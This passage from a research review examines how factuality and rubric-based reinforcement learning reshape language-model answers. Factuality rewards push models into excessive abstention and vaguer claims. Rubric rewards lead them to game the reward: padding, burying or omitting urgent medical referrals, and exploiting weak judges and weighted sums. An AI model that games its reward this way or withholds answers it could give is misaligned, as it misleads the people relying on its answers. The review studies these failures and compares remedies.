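*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* also uses an all-or-nothing reward for long answers, but without the KL penalty, to train MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. In the table, the number of correct claims per answer is the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were accurate, and the remaining claims are incorrect.

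| Questions | MiMo, correct | MiMo, incorrect | Qwen, correct | Qwen, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding (answers based on a given text) | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

The number of correct claims fell in five of the six cases. On LongFact, Qwen lost about six correct claims per answer and only two incorrect ones, a clear shift towards omission. The lack of a KL penalty is a likely reason these models lost more correct detail than the one trained by Chen and colleagues, although the models, data and judges also differed.

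The reward's penalty for low information density applied to bare answers rather than padded ones. It took 0.2 off an answer that only covered the question and nothing off a detailed one. But an answer lost a full point for a single unsupported claim, so adding detail to avoid the density penalty was worthwhile only when the risk of such a claim was low. The researchers then tried two other ways to restore detail. Rewarding an answer when a judge found it more informative than the original model's didn't raise the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly did, but accuracy was lower than with either alternative.

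On TriviaQA's short questions, Qwen's correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4% and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. Maths results were mixed. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, MiMo rose from 49.2% to 65.0% while Qwen stayed at 62.5%, and on the 2025 problems Qwen fell from 50.0% to 47.5%. In the MiMo run on TriviaQA, wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 steps, before correct answers rose much. The model evidently learns to abstain sooner than it learns to answer more questions correctly, so a run that stops early may end with most of the omissions and few of the gains in correct answers.

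Kang and colleagues found that training examples can also teach a model to leave things out. They hypothesize that on questions outside its knowledge, a model gives the response that did best on average across the unfamiliar questions in its training. Llama 2 7B guessed on such questions when a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong answer or an abstention earned −3. It abstained when an abstention earned 0 instead.

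For long answers, they illustrate the idea with the question of who Edith Wilson was. A model trained on detailed biographies full of unfamiliar facts falsely states that she married Lyndon Johnson. A model trained on biographies without those details answers only that she "was a former first lady", which is true but much less specific.

Their main experiment used reinforcement learning on biographies and plot summaries, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. A separate model, trained not to overrate unfamiliar claims, estimated the points. The trained model stated at least as many true facts as the model before reinforcement learning, and far fewer false ones. But in the printed samples, its answers became less detailed as the questions became less familiar. For example, its one-sentence summary of the film *The Whales of August* mentions two elderly sisters in Maine,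 while the earlier model's summary also named the town, the sisters and the actresses. Counts of facts can miss this loss of detail, because "in Maine" and "in Eastport, Maine" may each count as one fact.

### Justified abstention and shifted failure

An abstention rate alone can't show whether a model abstains on the right questions. Kang and colleagues trained two models on equal numbers of "I don't know" answers, assigned to unfamiliar questions for the first model and to random questions for the second. The first model abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

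The most direct way to check whether abstentions are justified is to make the trained model answer the questions it declined and compare its accuracy with the threshold users want. With a threshold of 50%, abstaining was justified if 15% of the forced answers are right, but if 70% are right, training has made the model withhold answers that users would want.

Chen and colleagues came close to this by retesting their trained model without the option to abstain. It answered 20.6% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 18.0% when it could abstain. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 5% of the previously declined questions right. The same calculation gives about 17% for GPQA. These are averages, so the declined questions could include a few that the model would have answered reliably. Checking for these would require grouping questions by how often the starting model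 gets them right.

The estimate for TruthRL is rougher. If the model that could abstain had the same knowledge as the model that always guessed, it would have been right on 12% to 22% of the questions it declined, well below TruthRL's threshold of 50%.

R-Tuning, one of the comparison methods that Wei and colleagues tested, failed badly by the same standard. It samples 256 answers to each training question and, if none is correct, teaches the model to say "I don't know". On the GSM8K maths problems, which were outside the training domain, correct answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4% and abstentions rose from 0.7% to 91.3%, a shifted failure compared with the model before training. But R-Tuning may have damaged the model's maths ability as well as its willingness to answer, because training on reference answers without any abstentions also lowered accuracy, to 16.3%.

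Two other features of evaluations can make abstention look better than it is. Some benchmarks include only unanswerable questions, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a long answer with no claims counts as fully correct. Qwen's share of fully correct biographies rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but human evaluators found that the model refused about 30% of the questions, which could account for much of the rise.

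Abstention also depends on the prompt. In the same paper, half the training prompts for one model included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. A fair comparison therefore needs the same instructions before and after training. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating several thresholds in turn to see whether the model's accuracy and error rate change as they should.

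### Direct measurements of hedging and vagueness

The evidence that factuality training makes answers vaguer is weaker than the evidence for abstention and omission, because it consists mostly of examples like the one about Maine. Chen and colleagues report that their VeriScore-trained model tended towards general, trivially true statements, but they give sample answers without counting how often this happened. The sample answers also come from two trained models, so they don't show how specific the answers were before training.

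Some researchers have counted hedges, though not before and after factuality training. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of the tested models' wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. The level of hedging was a weak guide to which answers were wrong, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If training made hedges more frequent without improving that score, readers would be no better able to tell which answers were wrong.

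*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) groups answers by how confident their wording is. For a system built on Qwen, claims with words such as "certainly" were right 79.9% of the time, those with "I believe" or "likely" 41.7%, and those with "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. This is the order a reader would hope for, but 67% of the answers had no such wording. Repeating the analysis on the same questions before and after training would show whether training adds hedges to doubtful claims or to all claims.

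More hedging or less specificity can be an improvement. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models on answers in which the hedge matches the model's measured confidence and the claim stays the same. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) makes uncertain claims less specific, and a higher confidence threshold gives more reliable but less detailed text. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to meet the level of factuality the user requests. With methods like these, "early in the century" would replace "in 1907" only when the model's confidence in the year was too low for the reader's purpose. A reward that gives both phrases the same credit favours the vague one even when the model is 90% sure of the year.

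## Medical and science checklists that leave out most ways to go wrong

Rewards for factual precision push a model to say less, whereas a checklist of what an answer should contain pushes it to say more. With a checklist, omissions become rarer, but padding and false claims may become more common. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues measured this on medical and science questions.

### The rubrics and the judges

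The questions came with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection of about 110,000 questions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write the criteria in three steps in *RubricHub*. Several models propose criteria after reading a reference answer, a second step merges their proposals, and a third adds criteria for whatever distinguishes exceptional answers from excellent ones. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria on average. Criteria that come from good answers tend to describe what good answers contain.

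Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, using rubrics to score its answers. All the rubric weights are positive, so the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. An answer also earns points for avoiding a fault, for example if it "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

In each domain, they trained one model with a weak judge and another with a strong judge. They checked both judges with a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

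| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medical | Agreement with panel, science | Wrongly marked as met, medical | Wrongly marked as met, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) also reports tests of the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations whose makers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria that give points for useful content and deduct points for faults.

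### Judges that misread the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the training judge's error every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the topic without making the required claim. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in medicine under the weak judge.

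The share of new credits that are mistakes can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before, because there are fewer correct new credits once real improvement slows. But HealthBench scores in the weak-judge run also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. In the strong-judge run, scores reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

*Rubric Dropout* found the same pattern with newer Qwen3 models and a different stronger judge. For its 8-billion-parameter medical model, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately produced the problem by planting known biases in a judge.

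### Faults that no criterion covers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric itself by having the panel compare the original model with the final strong-judge model on 500 medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. Of the 432 questions where both methods produced a clear winner, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304, while the reverse happened on only 8.

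The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These ratings indicate an error shift, since omissions became rarer while padding, irrelevant text and false claims became more common than before training. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

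Quality fell less in science than in medicine. Under the strong judge, overall quality fell by 0.31 points in science and 0.95 in medicine. Under the weak judge, it fell by 1.65 and 2.26, so the stronger judge more than halved the loss in both domains. Even under the strong judge, the trained science model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original when the judge had no rubric. A likely reason for the larger losses under the weak judge is that it gives credit for vague mentions, so padding raises the score more. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. Judge error and gaps in the rubric can therefore make each other worse, even though the researchers measured them separately.

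*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same starting model and RubricHub questions but a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In medicine, answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and the trained model won 3.1% of comparisons when GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric. In science, it won 38.6%, almost the same as in the original experiment.

The printed examples show what the extra text can look like. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen" and then started again. It recommended the same three antihistamines four times before the text broke off. In a physics problem, it correctly calculated that a force does 2π of work around a circle, but then added a "verification" step claiming that the force field was conservative, which would make the work zero.

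### What judges without a rubric prefer

Even without a rubric, a judge's instructions can favour short answers. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed their judge to score factual correctness by the number of false claims, giving 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. If one claim in ten is false both before and after training, an answer with 12 claims has about one false claim and scores 5, while an answer with 34 claims has about three and scores 3.

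The fall of 0.85 therefore doesn't prove that the model became less accurate per claim. Answers that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the number of criteria met was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (−0.01).

Changing the judge's instructions can reverse the result. Ryu and colleagues tested a model trained with a variant of their own reward. Its answers were nearly three times as long as the original's, and it won 20.7% of comparisons under the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues but 88.6% under another set. They didn't test the standard rubric-trained model under the second set, so that model might also do better there.

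Judges can also disagree under the same instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics three times in each of four domains, and had two judges compare the trained models with the original. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the original.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
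| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

For medicine, judges from four model families (GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek) have now preferred the original model, so that result is fairly convincing. The repeated runs also strengthen it, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each setting only once.

The science result is much less certain. The 37.6% and 38.6% both came from GPT-5.4, which is in the same family as GPT-5.6-luna. A judge from outside that family almost always preferred the trained model. The science rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came from a different collection, which could also explain some of the disagreement. In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained model more often than not, so training on rubrics doesn't always make answers worse.

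In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges from different families also confirmed the gains without seeing a rubric. The system retrieves documents and writes an answer from them, and both judges ranked every rubric-trained version above its retrieval-only counterpart. They did see a reference answer, which may have helped by giving them something to check the answers against.

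### Criteria for content and criteria for faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics cause the loss because they reward adding content far more than avoiding faults. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 questions by whether they cover what an answer contains (presence-based) or what it avoids (absence-based). Criteria carrying 1.1% of the weight fit neither group.

| Criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
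|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Gives safety advice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Makes no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

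These figures suggest the size of the incentive. Meeting more presence-based criteria added about 13.4 percentage points to the reward (0.902 × 14.9), while meeting fewer absence-based ones subtracted only 0.2 (0.086 × 2.0). Even if the trained model had failed every absence-based criterion, the loss would have been 4.4 points, about a third of the gain.

Safety advice increased most, probably because a sentence such as "consult a healthcare provider" fits almost any medical answer. Specific facts improved much less. This pattern also fits the rival explanation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, that the rule for adding up the criteria is at fault.

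Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the proposed cause is correlational. The correlation between presence-based criteria and longer answers is 0.53 among answers to the same question at eight points in training. Comparing each question with itself rules out the possibility that hard questions alone explain the pattern. But it doesn't rule out the effect of time, because any two things that increase during training will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

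On HealthBench, the trained model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points when judges rated it without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues see the smaller effects there as consistent with a better balance of criteria, since absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of HealthBench's weight. But HealthBench wasn't used in training, and these judges didn't see its criteria, so the balance can't explain why their ratings fell less. A simpler explanation is that answers to HealthBench questions grew to only 1.7 times their original length.

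### Whether faults can be listed

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but can't easily list every way the answer might be misleading, bloated, off-topic or wrong. This is true of specific faults. For example, few people would think, before training, to add "does not sign off and then start again" to a rubric about allergies.

The imbalance in RubricHub was also a choice. Li and colleagues tried penalizing faults, but the resulting model scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 without the penalties. They attributed the lower score to the judge's poor accuracy in applying the penalty criteria, and left the penalties out. HealthBench gives 76.1% of its weight to presence-based criteria, so it may also underestimate the value of penalties. Still, its physicians gave faults a much larger share of the weight than RubricHub does, which shows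 that a more balanced rubric is possible.

A rubric also doesn't need to name every fault separately. The broad error types that Wu and colleagues used cover padding and false claims of any kind. Ryu and colleagues tested whether general criteria like these, or heavier weights on existing criteria, would solve the problem. They also tested their own reward, which checks each sentence. In their results, precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

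| Medical model | Share of rubric met | Precision | Win rate against original | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier weights on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Sentence-level reward | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

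Increasing the weights is the most direct test of the proposed cause, and it barely helped. If the imbalance in weights were the main problem, the improvement should have been larger. The test isn't conclusive, though, because a language model chose the new weights separately for each answer, and even a heavy weight does little if the judge misses the fault or no criterion covers padding.

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They probably failed because each gets a single yes-or-no verdict. Suppose 20 of an answer's 40 sentences are unnecessary. The verdict stays at "not met" until all 20 are gone, so deleting just one doesn't change the reward. If the reward is instead the share of sentences that are necessary, deleting one raises it from 20/40 to 20/39, and each further deletion raises it again.

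For the sentence-level reward, a judge matches each criterion to the sentences that address it. Those sentences split one point of credit equally, so a fact that appears in four sentences earns each a quarter of a point. The judge then sets a credit threshold for the answer, and sentences below it count as unnecessary. The reward combines precision ($P$) and the share of the rubric met ($R$) as $2PR/(P+R)$, the same formula as VeriScore's combined score.

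The sample answer about the Eiffel Tower met only the criterion for location, so $R=0.2$. One of its three sentences was both necessary and correct, so $P=1/3$ and the reward is 0.25. Deleting the sentence about the Louvre raises $P$ to 1/2 and the reward to 0.29, while the standard reward would stay at 0.2.

This reward still led to some padding, but much less than the standard reward did. Conciseness fell from the original model's 5.58 to 4.49, whereas the standard reward had lowered it to 1.14. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73 and safety from 5.46 to 6.06, while factual correctness and relevance each fell by less than 0.1.

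*Rubricon* (2026) warns in its instructions for writing rubrics that a judge who checks only whether content is present will reward made-up content and punish answers that admit a gap. For example, a model can meet "lists at least three symptoms" by inventing the third. A criterion that contains the fact itself, such as "states that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy", prevents this. Criteria of this safer kind carry about half the weight in the RubricHub sample.

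### Stronger judges as a safeguard

A stronger judge helps, but the benefit levels off. When Li and colleagues trained the same model with different judges, its HealthBench score was 60.3 with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 62.3 with a 30-billion one, 66.4 with a 235-billion one and 66.2 with GPT-OSS-120B. In *QUBRIC* (2026), training with a 32-billion-parameter judge produced models about as good as training with a 235-billion one or a leading commercial model. The paper's explanation is that a judge's reliability in applying the rubric matters more than its general ability.

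A more reliable judge doesn't fill gaps in the rubric and can still reward padding. Ryu and colleagues found that their training judge agreed more closely with leading models about which criteria were met than GPT-OSS-120B did (a correlation of 0.72 against 0.61). Yet their medical answers grew to 3.8 times the original length, compared with 2.8 times in the run that used GPT-OSS-120B, although other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the extra growth.

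Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a safeguard that takes fewer resources and helps decide when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This drop in probability shrinks as training works. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising. But the method uses the same rubric, so it would miss the same faults.

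It's also unclear how much better the panel is than the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Medical experts had graded a separate set of answers criterion by criterion. For agreement with those grades, where 100 is perfect, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that the panel rejected may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between equally good judges.

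Experts checked only individual criteria, but the main finding about gaps in the rubric depends on overall ratings, all of which came from models. Having doctors compare answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric, would be a better test than adding another model to the panel.

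## Weighted sums that let easy criteria make up for a missed critical one

When a reward adds up points from a rubric, an answer can make up for a serious omission with a few easy points. Suppose someone writes that they have had chest pain for an hour, and the rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Answer A tells them to call an ambulance and adds little else. Answer B leaves out the ambulance but mentions acid reflux, rest and a follow-up appointment.

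| Criteria | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency (3): call an ambulance, don't drive, watch for warning signs | 3 met | 2 met (no ambulance) |
| Causes (4): heart attack, acid reflux, how tests tell them apart, no firm diagnosis yet | 2 met | 3 met |
| Aftercare (3): rest, follow-up appointment, changes to diet | 0 met | 2 met |
| Score when every criterion counts separately | 5/10 | 7/10 |
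| Score when a group counts only if all its criteria are met | 3/10 | 0/10 |

Grouping the criteria reverses the ranking, but easy criteria can still make up for the missed critical one. If B also recommended changes to diet, it would complete the aftercare group and tie with A. If it then explained the tests, it would beat A by 7 to 3 without mentioning an ambulance.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that medical answers get worse in rubric training mainly because points from easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, rather than because of the rubrics' content.

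### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

They trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions with the plain weighted sum as the reward, then scored it on HealthBench with two measures. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of 34 criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians and were not used in training. These include whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

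Coverage rose from 26.6 before training to 32.1 after it, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, which is an error shift. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested them every 50 steps, well over half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test message reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." Two of the physicians' criteria apply. The answer should recommend care with enough urgency and not bury the referral in a long text, and it should either ask for the missing details or explain what to do in the likely scenarios. The trained model's 10,890-character reply failed both criteria.

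The fall in appropriateness is well supported, but its exact size is uncertain because it depends on the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, the score fell only from 78.0 to 69.8, and under GPT-5.6-luna it fell from 33.7 to 14.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65), though it was noticeably worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

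Some of these answers include the critical advice but make it hard to find. In another example, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. The trained model can therefore fail the physicians' criteria either by omitting the referral, as Answer B does, or by surrounding it with other material.

### Why easy criteria come first

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model meets criterion $i$. Under a weighted sum, raising $p_i by one percentage point increases the expected reward in proportion to the criterion's weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water earn the same reward if they have the same weight. The decision takes medical reasoning that a small model may lack, whereas the model can already write the reminder. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the two tasks carry equal incentives but require different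 amounts of effort.

The researchers present this as an argument about the reward, not a proof of what training will do. To test a prediction of the argument without training a model, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions in ways that imitate what trained models do, then measured how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100.

Naming one more relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points to the reward. Recommending a high-risk test the patient didn't need barely changed the reward (+0.3), because no criterion forbade it. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points a harmless paraphrase added. If these effects are additive, an answer that drops the key advice and names one extra item gains about 6 points.

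However, adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points, more than naming things did. A model that follows this incentive would write long answers with real content, which is a different fault from skipping the hard criteria.

### Groups and failure clauses

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, rewrites each rubric once before training. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of handling a case, such as ruling out emergencies and planning tests. It then describes each group in a short paragraph. With $q_i=1$ if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

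$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$. The product is 1 only if the answer complies with every criterion in the group. In practice, no program multiplies anything. The judge reads the paragraph and gives a single verdict for the group.

Each paragraph also has a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the method combined 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four groups. The group for recognizing an emergency has a weight of 59, and an answer fails it if it presents the situation as non-urgent. An answer that does so loses about a quarter of the total weight, even if it gets everything else in the group right.

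Grouping also makes an improvement on one criterion count most when the model already meets the rest of the group most of the time. If an answer meets each criterion independently of the others, raising $p_i$ increases the expected score at a rate equal to the group's share of the weight times the probability that all the other criteria in the group hold. In a group of four equally weighted criteria, improving one raises the expected score 2.9 times as much as under the plain sum if the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, but only about a tenth as much as under the plain sum if it meets each of them 30% of the time.

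The table shows the edit tests repeated with the new reward and two simpler alternatives. One keeps the wording of every criterion and only tells the judge that all criteria in a group must hold. The other has the judge read the whole checklist and give the answer one overall score from 1 to 10.

| Edit | Plain sum | Grouped, same wording | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
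| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Grouping removes the gain from naming an item, and ProRubric penalizes the needless test. But deleting the key advice still lowers the score very little under any of the four rewards, although grouping should punish this fault most. Going by the formula, this may be because the untrained model's answer already fails the group for some other reason and so has no credit left to lose. The judge may also have found the same advice elsewhere in the answer.

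### Changing one part of the reward at a time

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with each of these rewards, and with several changes that kept the plain sum. All scores below are averages over three runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
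| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, most failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Plain sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Plain sum, changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Plain sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
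| Plain sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Compared with the plain sum, every reward that didn't score the criteria one by one and add them up raised appropriateness by 8 to 11 points and coverage slightly. The differences among these rewards are small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of up to 3.6 points). Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the researchers don't claim that a group of criteria must be scored all or nothing.

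Changing the weights didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed criteria about formatting and duplicates, and gave a negative weight to needless tests. The chest-pain example suggests why this wasn't enough. If calling an ambulance counts for 3 points instead of 1, Answers A and B tie at 7 out of 12, and one more easy criterion puts B ahead again.

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and hardly changed appropriateness. The researchers conclude that length is not the cause, but the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test shows only that this much shortening isn't enough. A separate comparison does suggest that something besides length matters. When ProRubric and the plain-sum model both had to answer within 2,048 tokens, a blind judge preferred ProRubric's answers in 83% of the medical comparisons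 with a clear winner. This test may favour ProRubric a little, since the limit is more likely to cut off the model that writes more.

With a KL penalty of 0.01, coverage fell back towards its starting level and appropriateness barely changed. A penalty of 0.04 restored most of the lost appropriateness, but the researchers say it did so only by stopping the model from learning. That is nearly right, though about a third of the gain in coverage remained. Combining the KL penalty with ProRubric looks more useful, because with a penalty of 0.01 that model kept nearly half of its gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness.

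No model trained by reinforcement learning reached the untrained model's appropriateness score of 54.1. The researchers give two reasons. The first is that the untrained model scores well by giving cautious answers, which fail most of the specific requirements, so higher coverage comes with some loss of appropriateness. The second is that ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so more material can still earn more reward.

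Their own results cast doubt on both explanations. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated sample answers from RubricHub, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric's score on HealthBench, so higher coverage doesn't require less appropriate answers. It did lower the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points. The versions with a single group or one overall score lost as much appropriateness as the version with several groups, even though they have no group scores to add up.

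### Missing criteria or the sum

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed a similar decline on rubrics that leave out important faults, and suggested adding targeted criteria for faults as a next step. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disagrees with this diagnosis, because in its experiment the same criteria did less damage when the reward combined them differently.

In one appendix experiment, they test the rival explanation quite directly by adding to every rubric a criterion that requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

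| Appropriateness after training | Plain sum | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 44.1 | 43.1 |

Adding one missing criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much as grouping the original ones (34.2 against 34.9), and coverage rose slightly too. The researchers leave this criterion out of their method because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason not to count the gain as a success for ProRubric, but the experiment is still the right test of whether a missing criterion contributes to the decline. Both changes help, and they help more together, so the results rule out neither the missing criterion nor the plain sum as a cause.

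The success of a single general criterion is surprising, because Mahmoud and colleagues' medical result barely changed when Ryu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two such criteria. Weight may partly explain the difference, since the new criterion here had as much weight as an average ProRubric group, or between a sixth and a third of the new total. The two experiments also measured success differently.

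Changing only the sum is hard. A judge who gives one overall score can mark an answer down for faults that the checklist doesn't mention. The edit tests suggest that this happened, since the overall score fell by 4.5 points for a needless test that no criterion forbade. ProRubric's failure clauses add new content to the rubric. Removing most of them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, but the new descriptions still contained some wording about failure.

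Grouping the criteria with their wording unchanged is the cleanest test. It recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness at both model sizes (8.9 of 28.1 points for the 4B model and 11.4 of 33.0 for the 8B). But the judge gave a new verdict on each group, and it may have been stricter than when it checked each criterion separately. Using a formula to combine the separate verdicts would settle this.

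Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, did keep the criteria and verdicts fixed, and found little benefit from changing how to combine them. With one judge, simple weighting picked the better of two answers 73.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% to 72.6% for the three alternatives. With another judge, the best alternative improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. This doesn't contradict the training results, because the study scored existing answers, and its alternatives weighted or nested the criteria without requiring every criterion in a group to be met. A model in training can search for answers that exploit a scoring rule, and such answers may be rare in a fixed test set.

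Criteria with equal weights may still have unequal influence on a plain sum. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. With such judges, a criterion's influence is its weight times the gap between the average score of answers that meet it and the average score of those that don't. If the gap is 0.9 for mentioning rest and 0.5 for a clear referral, and the weights are equal, mentioning rest counts almost twice as much.

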